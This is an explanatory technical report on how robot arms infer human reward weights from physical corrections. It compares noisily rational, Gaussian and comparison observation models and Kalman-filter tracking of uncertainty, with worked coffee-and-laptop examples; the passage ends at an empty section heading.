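# Noise and Dependence in Sequences of Physical Corrections to Robots

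## How does a robot learn what a person wants from being pushed?

In learning from physical corrections, a robot infers what a person wants from the forces that person applies to it while it works. The robot is usually an arm doing a household job beside someone. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its route passes too close to an open laptop. The person at the desk pushes the arm to one side. Roboticists call this push a correction, and they have to work out what the arm should do once the person lets go.

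Conventionally, a robot that is pushed goes back to its old route. Impedance control, the most common scheme for arms that people touch, makes the arm behave like a spring and damper attached to a planned path: the further someone pushes it away, the harder it pulls back. This is fast, and it is safe because the arm yields to a hand. However, the planned path stays fixed, so a person can change where the arm is but not where it is heading, as Losey and O'Malley (2017) observed in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Someone who dislikes the route past the laptop has to hold the arm away from that route until the cup has passed.

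The alternative is to treat the push as information. A robot plans the path that scores best under its objective, a scoring rule supplied by its designer. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) reasoned that if a person intervenes on purpose, something is probably wrong with the path, and so with the objective. The push is then evidence about the right objective, and the arm can use it to replan the rest of its current task.

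### The hidden objective

A trajectory is the series of positions a robot passes through, or plans to pass through, during a task. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as its distance from the laptop or the tilt of the cup. Reward weights are numbers saying how much the person cares about each feature. Together they give every trajectory a score:

R(ξ;θ) = θ·Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, each summed over all the positions in the trajectory, and θ is the list of reward weights. The dot means to multiply each feature value by its weight and add the products.

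Suppose a robot scores routes on two features, distance from the laptop and directness, each from 0 to 1. The straight route scores 0.1 for distance and 0.9 for directness, and a detour scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the robot gives distance a weight of 0 and directness a weight of 1, the straight route totals 0.9 and the detour 0.7, so the robot takes the straight route.

Because only the person knows θ, Bajcsy and colleagues describe the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ, and the pushes are observations of it. They are unusual observations because they also move the arm and require effort from the person, which the full version of the reward penalises.

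An arm that must respond within a second or so cannot solve such a problem exactly. One of the shortcuts Bajcsy and colleagues take is to have the robot plan as though it will learn θ at the next moment. As a result, the robot never moves in a particular way just to find out what the person thinks of that motion, and it learns only from the pushes the person happens to give.

### From a push to an intended trajectory

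A force at a single instant has no distance from a laptop and no directness, so the scoring rule cannot be applied to it directly. The robot first converts the push into an intended trajectory, the path it supposes the person wanted:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹u_h

The robot's planned path is ξ_r, and the intended path is ξ_h. The push u_h is a list with one entry for each moment of the path. The entry at the moment of contact is the measured force, and all the others are zero. The positive number μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The matrix A, through its inverse A⁻¹, sets the shape of the bend by tying each point on the path to its neighbours.

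For example, A might penalise differences between the displacements of neighbouring points. On a path of five points with both ends fixed, a push that moves the middle point ten centimetres would then move the points on either side of it by five. Without that coupling, only the middle point would move, and the "intended" path would be the old one with a spike in it.

Losey and O'Malley introduced the idea of bending the path this way. They derived the shape of the bend by trading off the work done along the person's force against jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because people's own reaching movements keep jerk low. They also assumed that the person's future force would equal the current one. In their scheme, μ sets how much control the person has over the path relative to the robot. When μ is large, a light touch bends the path a long way, and as μ approaches zero, the person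 can hardly bend it at all.

The designer thus constructs the intended trajectory rather than observing it in the person. Bajcsy and colleagues used a version of A based on acceleration, while *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the same work, used one based on velocity. The same push can produce different intended trajectories under the two versions, and so teach the robot somewhat different things.

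### From the intended trajectory to the weights

Bayes' rule revises a belief in light of evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to one. In this field, the robot's belief is its probability distribution over possible reward weights.

Suppose the person with the coffee either cares about the laptop or does not, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that they care. A sideways push has probability 0.6 if they care and 0.1 if they do not, since people sometimes knock into the robot's arm by accident. After one push, the robot multiplies each starting probability by the matching probability of a push, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for caring and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for not caring. The probability that the person cares is now 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. A second identical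 push raises it to 0.8, and a third to 0.96. Choosing numbers like 0.6 is a separate problem that requires a model of how people push.

Rescaling is easy with two hypotheses, but real weights vary continuously and there may be many of them. Even ten weights with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and the robot has to rescale the probability of every one while the person's hand is still on the arm. Many systems therefore keep only the most probable θ, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and discard the rest of the belief.

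Losey and colleagues measured how much a robot loses by keeping only a best estimate instead of a full belief. Their simulation had the same structure as the example, with one weight that is either 0 or 1 and a starting probability of 0.1 for the correct value. The robot had to carry a cup close to table height. The robot with the full belief learned faster. When the simulated person behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, its normalised regret (the reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour) was 0.55, against 0.62 for the robot with only a best estimate. Losey and colleagues call the difference negligible beside the gap to plain impedance control. That seems fair for this problem, but a single unknown weight in a flat world is about the easiest case there is. A best estimate alone also doesn't record how sure the robot is.

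For the best estimate, Bayes' rule boils down to a very short formula:

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The robot raises the weights of features that the push increased and lowers the weights of features that it decreased. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the formula from a bell-shaped prior centred on the robot's initial guess. The step size α is the variance of that prior, so each push changes the weights more when the robot is less certain of its initial guess.

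In the coffee example, the push bends the straight route into the detour, which raises distance from the laptop by 0.4 and lowers directness by 0.2. With α = 2, the weight on distance rises from 0 to 0.8 and the weight on directness falls from 1 to 0.6. The straight route now scores 0.62 and the detour 0.82, so one push has reversed the ranking. With α = 1, the two routes would have tied at 0.76, and the person would have had to push again.

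The robot plans a new path from the new weights instead of adopting the bent one, so what it learned at this laptop also applies to a second laptop further along the desk. Losey and colleagues tested how much this helps in a simulation where a robot had to keep coffee away from a laptop. After four corrections, the robot that learned weights kept clear without help. A robot that adopted each bent path and learned no weights accumulated local changes to its path and needed more corrections.

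The evidence from real people is encouraging but limited. Bajcsy and colleagues had ten participants work with a seven-jointed arm on three fifteen-second tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it low over a table and keeping it away from a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the task error. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the impedance-controlled robot 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable (4.7 against 4.9), and one said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

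Each task had only one weight to correct, though, and the experimenters had chosen the right answer and shown participants the path to aim for. The study shows that an arm can recover a known target from pushes, but not that it can learn what people would have asked for on their own.

### Where the method came from

The update formula is older than its use on pushes. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) considered search engines and film recommendations, where users rarely supply the best answer but often supply a better one. For example, someone who skips the first search result and clicks on the second and fourth has shown that those two should have come first. They called this arrangement coactive learning. Their algorithm adds the features of the improved answer to the weights and subtracts those of the original, which is the formula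 above with α = 1.

They also proved that if every correction closes at least some fixed fraction of the gap to the best answer, the system's average shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Corrections that close less than that fraction add a penalty to the bound on the shortfall, and if people keep making them, more rounds will not remove it. In search records from 16 students, the ranking implied by the clicks was better than the original for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent.

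*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to robot arms. A Baxter robot handled groceries at a checkout. A user could switch an arm into a mode where the motors cancel its weight, then take hold of it and move one point of the proposed path. The method asks users only for improvements because ideal demonstrations are hard to give. The demonstrator must supply the configuration of the whole arm at every moment, consistently in space and time. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to household chores on a second robot, the PR2.

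In that work, a correction improved the robot's next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot learn during the task, so that a push changes how the arm moves for the rest of it. They derived the coactive formula differently, as an approximate solution to the hidden-objective problem, and they acknowledge the similarity. The 2021 journal version added the comparison with a full belief and included later work on changing one weight at a time. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still uses the linear reward, the bent path and the single best estimate, and adds spoken language as a second source of evidence.

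### Two assumptions

The method assumes that the person intended every change in every feature that a push causes, but people seldom push a robot's arm that precisely. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the push, so a robot can fit the correction perfectly and still learn the wrong reason. Abi Nader and colleagues measured the problem with a simulated arm that had to move away from its goal to avoid an obstacle. Learning from pushes alone left an error of 0.10 in the weights, and adding a sentence about what the push was for reduced it to 0.04.

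A robot may infer too much from even a well-aimed push. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) worked with 876 corrections from 120 people and assumed only that a person prefers the corrected path to the one it replaced. The corrected path may be an acceptable way out of a bad position but far from the person's ideal.

The other assumption is that each push counts as separate evidence. In the coffee example, three pushes raised the robot's probability from 0.1 to 0.96 because each multiplied the odds by six. This is valid only if the pushes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the reward weights and the robot's current plan are known, earlier pushes don't help predict the next one. Bajcsy and colleagues adopt this assumption in half a sentence. The journal version adds a footnote citing *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences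 of Physical Corrections*, in which Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) object that the corrections in a series are interconnected. If the person at the desk used three shoves to make one sideways move, and the second and third added no information, the probability should have stopped at 0.4.

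## How can an imprecise push be turned into a probability?

A robot needs an observation model to get probabilities like the 0.6 and 0.1 in the coffee example from a real push. This model is a formula for how probable a push would be if the person had a particular set of reward weights. It must allow for error because people seldom move a robot's arm exactly as they intend.

### Why pushes miss

A gripper's position and orientation take six numbers to specify. Many of the arms in this research have seven joints, one more than they need, so the elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. Someone steering the gripper also has to manage the elbow and work against the arm's inertia, which makes the arm slow to start and hard to turn.

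In a study at the robot maker KUKA, Tuma, Monetti and colleagues had 16 people guide a seven-jointed arm by hand (*Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*, 2026). Sometimes the motors only cancelled the arm's weight, and sometimes they also drove the arm in the direction of the person's force. When people tapped two boxes 60 centimetres apart in time with a metronome, they used an average of 222 joules in half a minute without the extra drive and about 185 with it. When they traced a rectangle with a marker, they used about 21 joules either way. Tuma and colleagues also saw more frequent and more aggressive changes of course when the motors only cancelled the weight. Inertia therefore seems to spoil quick shoves more than careful ones. However, a person correcting a working robot also pushes against motors that are following a path, which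 the motors in this study were not.

The size of the error also depends on who is pushing and how much practice they have had. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares hand-guiding with joysticks and gestures, reports that demonstrations with much hesitation or repeated reorientation were less likely to replay successfully. It also reports that when people repeated a demonstration, their later attempts were usually more direct.

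Even a well-executed push has side effects. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. The person can attend to only one arm at a time, and pushing that arm away from an obstacle moves it closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag. A robot that treated every effect of the push as intended would conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) report in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that their users tended to correct more than one feature by accident.

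People also stop correcting the robot before the path is perfect. A person who has moved the cup halfway to where they want it may not think the rest is worth the effort. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) describe a correction as a noisy improvement on what the robot was doing.

The quality of the results seems to depend on which part of the push is used. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who were supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. People usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole, and the release point alone was a nearly complete guide to the goal. Adding the moment at which the person stepped in did not improve the robot's guess. The start of the push was a less complete guide. When the robot had only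 the place where the person took hold and the initial velocity, adding the timing did improve the guess, except once the very latest corrections were included.

That is a difficulty for the methods in this report, because they build the intended trajectory from the force at a single moment. A hole in a board is also an unusually clear target. Someone keeping coffee away from a laptop has no mark on the desk to aim for, so their release points are probably more scattered.

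### Random and systematic error

Random errors scatter evenly around what the person meant, so averaging over many pushes reduces them. Suppose the person wants to raise the distance feature by 0.4 and each push misses by about 0.2 in either direction. The average of 25 pushes will typically be within about 0.04 of the right value. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, which go in the same direction every time. If the person also pulls the arm 0.1 too far on every push, that 0.1 error remains in the average no matter how many pushes the robot uses.

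Losey and colleagues simulated a person whose pushes were both scattered and biased. This person wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. A robot that adjusted every feature after each push learned that closeness to the body mattered, and the person then had to correct that mistake. They corrected this robot during 5.24 time steps on average, against 3.56 for a robot that adjusted only the feature that had changed most. Because the simulation combined both errors, these figures don't show how much of the extra correction was due to the bias.

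Steady bias is harder to separate from random scatter in corrections by real people. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored about 1,950 corrections by 60 people for precision, but the score combines position and rotation errors into a single number. A steady pull to the left and an even scatter in all directions could get the same score.

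### The noisily rational model

The standard observation model assumes that people usually do what is good for them and sometimes do something worse. Losey and colleagues write it as

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ)) dũ

Here x is the state of the arm, u_r is what the motors are doing and u_h is the push. Q is the total reward, under weights θ, if the person makes that push now and the robot behaves perfectly from then on. The integral in the denominator adds up the same quantity over every push ũ the person could have made, so that the probabilities sum to one.

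Suppose there are only three possible pushes, with Q values of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The best push is the most likely one, and each unit of lost reward makes a push about 2.7 times less likely.

A rationality coefficient, β, controls how steeply the probability falls. Bobu and colleagues multiply the reward by β before taking the exponential. With β at 0, each of the three pushes has a probability of one third, and with β at 3, the best one has a probability of 0.95. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the reward weights, so a robot cannot learn both from pushes alone. Bobu and colleagues fix the scale of the weights by requiring θ to have a length of one.

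Cognitive scientists had already used the exponential form to model how people choose actions, and it also follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Among all probability distributions with the same average reward, the exponential one is the most spread out, so it adds the fewest assumptions about how people behave. That makes it a sensible default when nothing else is known about the errors.

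Q makes this version hard to compute, because the robot has to work out the best way to carry on after every possible push, for every candidate θ.

### Scoring the path and the effort

Since the robot already turns each push into an intended trajectory, it can score that trajectory instead. Losey and colleagues replace the model over actions with

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

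R is the reward of a whole path, as before, and the second term represents effort. It is the sum of the squared distances between corresponding points on the intended and planned paths, multiplied by a positive number λ. Under the model, a larger λ makes people more likely to settle for small changes.

The effort term gives the person a reason to stop pushing. Without it, the model would predict that someone who cared about the laptop would push the arm most of the way to the best available path, so a gentle nudge would be evidence that they hardly cared. The term allows for the possibility that the person cares a good deal but doesn't want to push hard against the arm.

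However, distance along the path is only a stand-in for force. In the earlier five-point example, the push on the middle point gave displacements of 5, 10 and 5 centimetres, whose squares add up to 150. The same force applied one point nearer the start would move the three free points by 7.5, 5 and 2.5 centimetres, and the squares would add up to 87.5. The second push would therefore get little more than half the penalty, even though the person pushed just as hard. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by squaring the measured force instead.

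To test whether people trade precision against effort, Wang and colleagues compared the precision of each correction in the 2025 experiment with the torque the person had applied over time. In six groups of participants, the correlations ran from 0.01 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 would mean that harder corrections were always more precise. The researchers take this as support for the trade-off, but the evidence looks weak to me. With 153 to 482 corrections in each group, only two of the six correlations are clearly different from zero, and the highest accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in precision.

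 The comparison is also indirect, since a robot that has strayed further needs a harder push whatever the person thinks about effort.

### The normaliser

The model over trajectories still needs a normaliser, which sums the scores of every path the person could have wanted. A path with 100 points for a seven-jointed arm is a list of 700 numbers. Even with ten possible values for each number, there are 10⁷⁰⁰ paths. The robot can't skip the sum, because the total depends on the weights θ. Weights that give some other path a very high score have a large normaliser, which lowers the probability of the path the person chose.

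Laplace's approximation replaces the sum with a formula. It takes the exponent, call it f, and fits a parabola to it at its highest point, ξ*. The exponential of a downward parabola is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve is known exactly:

∫ exp(f(ξ)) dξ ≈ exp(f(ξ*)) · √((2π)ᵏ / |H|)

Here k is the number of dimensions, and |H| measures how sharply f curves downwards at the peak. A sharper peak has less area under it. The robot now has to find only the best path for each θ instead of scoring every path.

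Losey and colleagues simplify further. They fit the parabola at the robot's own planned path, ξ_r, and their result keeps only the height there. The effort at that point is zero, so the normaliser becomes exp(R(ξ_r; θ)) and the model becomes

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The effort term is the same for every θ, so it no longer affects what the robot learns. Only the difference in reward between two paths remains, and combining it with the bell-shaped prior gives the short update formula from the previous section.

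Taking the normaliser at the robot's planned path is quick, but it can be inaccurate for weights quite different from the robot's current ones, because the reward then peaks at a different path. Suppose that moving the path by a distance d adds θd to the reward and subtracts d² for effort, where θ is how much the person cares about the change. The exact normaliser is then proportional to exp(θ²/4), and the probability of the push is proportional to exp(−(d − θ/2)²). A push of 0.5 fits best with a θ of 1, because a person with a larger θ would have pushed further. If the normaliser is taken at the robot's own path instead, the part of the probability that depends on θ is exp(θd), which grows with θ. Only the prior then keeps the robot's estimate of θ finite.

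Other approximations keep more of the information. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* divides by the exponential of the best score the person could have achieved under each θ, which in this small example gives the same answer as the exact sum. For full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues add up scores over a sample of 1,500 paths, generated by choosing weights at random and planning the best path for each. They concede that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, although it worked well in practice.

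### Gaussian error and simple comparison

Another approach is to put the error on the features. Losey and O'Malley assume in their 2018 paper that the person has the best path under θ in mind and that its features come out slightly wrong:

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ)) + n

Here ξ*(θ) is the best path under θ, and n is a random error drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. A covariance matrix sets how large the errors in each feature tend to be and how errors in different features vary together. If moving the cup sideways usually lengthens its path too, the designer can include that relationship in the matrix. This model also suits the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate and its uncertainty.

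The model makes the strong assumption that people always aim for the best path, though they may miss it in any direction. It therefore cannot represent someone who deliberately stops half-way. It also assumes that the errors average out to zero. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, so they ran simulations with biased corrections.

The comparison model drops the claim about the best path altogether. It assumes only that the corrected path is better than the original:

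R(ξ_h; θ) > R(ξ_r; θ)

In its strict form, this rules out every θ that ranks the other path above the corrected one and doesn't distinguish among the rest. A softer form applies the noisily rational model to a choice between just these two paths, so a θ gains more support the more it favours the corrected one.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) extends the comparison. The robot generates altered versions of the person's input and learns a reward that scores the real input above them. The reward is a set of neural networks, so nobody has to list the features in advance. However, scoring the input above alterations in every direction assumes that it is the best path nearby, which is not true of a correction that stops half-way.

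### One push under three models

The coffee example shows how much the models can differ. As before, the straight route scores 0.1 for distance and 0.9 for directness, and the detour scores 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose the person could also have pushed harder and produced a wide detour, which scores 0.9 and 0.2. The robot initially assigns equal probability to two sets of weights. The mild set gives distance and directness a weight of 1 each, while the strong set gives distance a weight of 4 and directness a weight of 1.

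| Path | Reward, mild weights | Reward, strong weights | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight route | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Detour (the push) | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Wide detour | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The wide detour moves the path twice as far as the ordinary one, so it costs four times the effort.

In the trajectory model, the robot subtracts each path's effort from its reward, takes the exponential and divides by the total over the three paths. The detour's probability is then 2.72/6.79, or 0.40, under the mild weights and 12.18/35.94, or 0.34, under the strong weights. In the Gaussian model, the robot ignores effort and compares the detour with the best path under each set of weights. The detour is the best path under the mild weights, so the error is zero. Under the strong weights the best path is the wide detour, and the push missed it by 0.4 in distance and 0.5 in directness. If the typical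 error in each feature is 0.3, a miss that large is about a tenth as likely as no miss. The comparison model uses only the detour's gain over the straight route, which is 0.2 under the mild weights and 1.4 under the strong weights.

| Observation model | Support for mild weights | Support for strong weights | Probability of strong weights after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory model, exact normaliser | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
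| Trajectory model, normaliser taken at the robot's path | 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian error on features | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Comparison, strict | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Comparison, soft | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Only the ratio between the two support columns matters. From the same push, one robot infers that the person almost certainly has mild preferences, another leans towards strong ones, and a third learns nothing about which is more likely.

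The models differ in what they assume about why the person stopped where they did. The Gaussian model assumes the detour is roughly what they wanted. The trajectory model allows that they wanted more but found it too much work, so the strong weights remain nearly as plausible as the mild ones. The comparison model doesn't use the stopping point. More computation can't settle which model is right, because that depends on how people behave. The jump from 0.46 to 0.77 comes entirely from the shortcut in the normaliser, since both rows use the same model of the person.

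The probability also depends on which alternatives the robot believes the person had. Suppose the person was sitting down and could not have reached far enough to make the wide detour. With only two paths in the normaliser, the probability of the strong weights rises from 0.46 to 0.61, because the detour they made is now the best one available to them. If the robot's list instead contains two almost identical wide detours, the probability falls from 0.46 to 0.39, although nothing about the person or the push has changed. A robot that samples its alternatives can have this problem, because a region of similar paths counts for more when more samples happen to fall in it.

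*I Know What You Meant* (2020) addresses the first of these difficulties for full demonstrations. The robot compares what the person did only with trajectories it is confident they could have produced, which it generates from the person's own inputs, for example by making small random changes to those inputs. This helps keep the robot from mistaking the best effort of someone with limited reach or control for a half-hearted one. But if the robot leaves out something the person could easily have done, it will infer too much from their choice, as it does in the example when the wide detour is removed.

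### Is human error really random?

In the noisily rational model, people can make mistakes, but the probability of a mistake depends only on how much reward it loses. If pulling the cup five centimetres towards the body loses as much reward as pushing it five centimetres away, the two are equally likely. Critics object that human errors are systematic. People have a stronger side and a shorter reach in some directions, and a heavy arm keeps moving in the direction it was already going.

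Bias in a person's pushes matters more when it is large compared with the scatter. Suppose the person doesn't care how close the cup is to their body, but each push brings it nearer by 0.1 on average, with a scatter of 0.3. A robot that assumes unbiased errors and treats the pushes as independent will typically need about 50 pushes before it favours the wrong conclusion by 16 to 1. If the bias is as large as the scatter, five pushes are enough to favour it by 12 to 1. A small bias is therefore tolerable over a short task but harmful when a robot learns from the same person for weeks.

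The direct evidence against the noisily rational model concerns when people push. In their 2026 analysis of timing, Wang and colleagues trained one neural network to predict interventions from seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. They gave another network only the model's measure of optimality. The network with seven features predicted better, especially once late corrections were included. Removing the optimality measure made most of its later predictions worse, so reward does influence people, along with other things. The result provides little evidence about the direction or strength of a push. The reward in this test also counted only the length of the path, and a richer reward might have closed some of the gap between the networks.

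In the model's defence, Bobu and colleagues present it as a useful choice rather than a description of how people think. A robot can also lower β when pushes fit the model badly, so that it learns less from them. Designers can add known patterns to the model. The effort term accounts for people who stop early, and a list of realistic alternatives accounts for people who cannot reach. Both additions work only for patterns the designer has thought of, and the weak correlations between effort and precision suggest that the effort term, the more popular of the two, captures little of what people do.

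Falling back on the comparison model helps with some errors because it requires only that the new path be better than the old one, no matter how far the push fell short or why. But the usual update for that model still treats every feature that changed as intended. If someone moves the cup away from the laptop but always accidentally drags it towards themselves, each push improves the path, and the robot keeps learning that they want the cup close to them.

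## How does the robot keep track of what it does not yet know?

When a push has two possible explanations, a robot that stores only its best estimate can't record its uncertainty about which is right. Losey and O'Malley open *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* with an example. A robot carries coffee past a laptop that has a table near it. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the table. Because both distances have grown, the fixed-rate update raises both weights, and from then on the robot avoids both objects. If the person was happy for the coffee to cross the table, they have to push the arm back over it to correct the unintended change.

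Avoiding both may well be the best guess after one push, but the robot then treats its guess about the table as settled. It doesn't look for a chance to check that guess, and its plans don't allow for it being wrong.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough for a robot to identify the reward function, because several can explain the same behaviour equally well.

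### A Kalman filter for corrections

Losey and O'Malley use a Kalman filter that treats each correction as a noisy reading of the person's reward weights. The robot stores its best estimate of the weights, θ̂, and a covariance matrix, P. The diagonal of P holds the variance for each weight, and the square root of that variance is the typical size of the error. The other entries show how errors in different weights vary together.

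The filter needs a model of how the weights change between corrections. Losey and O'Malley treat them as constant apart from a small random change:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + m(t)

The change m is called process noise, and a covariance matrix M sets its size. The noise accounts for people who don't know exactly what they want.

The filter also needs a model of how the weights produce a correction. Losey and O'Malley use the Gaussian model from the previous section, in which the features of the corrected path equal those of the person's best path plus a random error with covariance N.

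A standard Kalman filter works only if the readings change linearly with the weights. Here a path planner uses the weights to choose a path, and the path's features need not change linearly with them. The robot therefore uses the slope at its current estimate, a matrix H. Each entry of H is the rate at which one feature of the best path changes as one weight increases. If the laptop is so far away that no sensible path goes near it, the entries for the laptop feature are close to zero. Losey and O'Malley use this "extended" filter to explain the method, but their simulations used an unscented filter, which runs a handful of candidate weights through the planner instead of using a slope.

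From these pieces the robot computes the gain:

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

With one weight and an H of 1, the gain is (P + M)/(P + M + N), which is the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the robot's ignorance rather than the imprecision of the push. The gain is near 1 when the robot knows little about the weight and the push is precise, and near 0 when the robot already knows the weight well.

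The gain sets both updates:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

new P = (I − KH)(P + M)

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The difference in features is the same as in the older rule, because the robot's planned path is the best path under its current estimate, so its features are the ones that estimate predicts. The only change to the first formula is that the matrix K replaces the fixed learning rate α.

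Suppose a robot is fairly sure about the laptop (variance 0.01) and unsure about the table (variance 1). The noise variance is 0.25 for each feature, H is the identity matrix and there is no process noise. A push raises both distances by 0.5 more than the robot predicted.

| | Distance from laptop | Distance from table |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before the push | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gain | 0.01/0.26 = 0.038 | 1/1.25 = 0.8 |
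| Change in weight | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| Variance after the push | 0.0096 | 0.2 |
| Change in weight at a fixed rate of 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The last row uses the average of the two gains as a fixed learning rate. At that rate, the robot changes the laptop weight, which was already nearly right, eleven times as much as the filter does, and the table weight about half as much.

The identity matrix makes the arithmetic easy, but a real H would be different. If the reward contains only the learned features, doubling every weight doesn't change the best path. No correction can then reveal the overall size of the weights, so H is zero in the direction that scales them all together.

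The push does not appear in the formula for the new P. A second push like the first would lower the table variance from 0.2 to 0.11, and so would a push in the opposite direction, although two contradictory pushes ought to leave the robot less sure. (With a curved model, earlier pushes do have an indirect effect, because they change the estimate at which the robot computes H.) The filter's confidence therefore depends on how many pushes it has received and how precise the designer said they would be. If the errors in successive pushes are positively correlated, the filter becomes overconfident.

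### Two explanations for one push

The filter doesn't solve the original laptop problem after one push. If the robot starts equally unsure about both objects and both distances grow equally, the two weights rise equally and the two variances fall equally. The covariance becomes useful at the next push.

Suppose the laptop and the table are so close together that a push reveals only the sum of their weights. Both estimates start at 0 with a variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the push indicates a sum of 1. The filter raises each estimate to 0.44. Each variance falls to 0.56, and the covariance between the weights becomes −0.44. The negative sign means that if one weight is higher than the robot's estimate, the other is probably lower.

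Later the laptop is on its own, and a push there indicates that its weight is 1. The filter raises the laptop weight to 0.83 and lowers the table weight to 0.14, although nobody has pushed the arm near the table. The laptop now explains most of the first push, so there is less reason to think the person cared about the table. A fixed-rate rule that had reached 0.44 for the table would leave that weight unchanged until someone corrected it.

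If the two objects never separate, more pushes can make the robot's estimate of the sum of the weights as precise as needed, but the variance of each weight levels off at 0.5. Ngui and colleagues found a similar limit in their experiments with environment edits, in which a person moves the objects without changing the robot's motion. They put a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach several neural networks that the arm should avoid only the laptop. When only the arm moved in the training examples, every network learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the laptop was moved away from the cup, one network, which received hand-built descriptions of where the arm was relative to each object, learned roughly the right feature.

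Ngui and colleagues produced the examples themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop. Their method also keeps no belief over reward weights that the robot could use to decide when to ask for such an edit. A covariance matrix of the weights could serve this purpose, since a large negative entry between two weights identifies the pair of objects to separate.

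### When people change their minds

Without process noise, a Kalman filter gives each push less weight than the one before. With a starting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, this weight, called the gain, is 0.8 for the first push, 0.44 for the second and 0.01 for the hundredth. If the person then changes their mind, the robot needs about another hundred pushes to move its estimate halfway to the new value.

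Process noise keeps the gain from shrinking toward zero. If the designer adds a variance of 0.01 between pushes, the gain settles at about 0.18, and when a preference changes, the robot's estimate gets halfway to the new value within four pushes. However, the robot also keeps reacting to random error. For a person whose preferences never change, the typical error in the estimate stays at about 0.16, whereas without process noise it would have fallen to 0.05 after a hundred pushes.

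*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a different kind of drift, the change in people's responses as they get used to a robot. Its method gives recent observations more weight. The model lags behind the person's changing responses if its memory is too long, but discards useful data and becomes erratic if its memory is too short.

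The right amount of process noise cannot be determined from the pushes alone. A person whose corrections vary may be changing their mind or just pushing carelessly, and the two call for opposite settings. The random-walk model also suits gradual change better than sudden change. When a second person takes over the robot, or the first one closes the laptop, the designer would do better to raise the variance once than to keep the process noise high all the time. Abi Nader and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that preferences stay fixed within each episode. Losey and O'Malley include process noise in their filter, but their simulated person's preferences never change, so their results don't show how well the filter copes with drift.

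### Choosing where to be corrected

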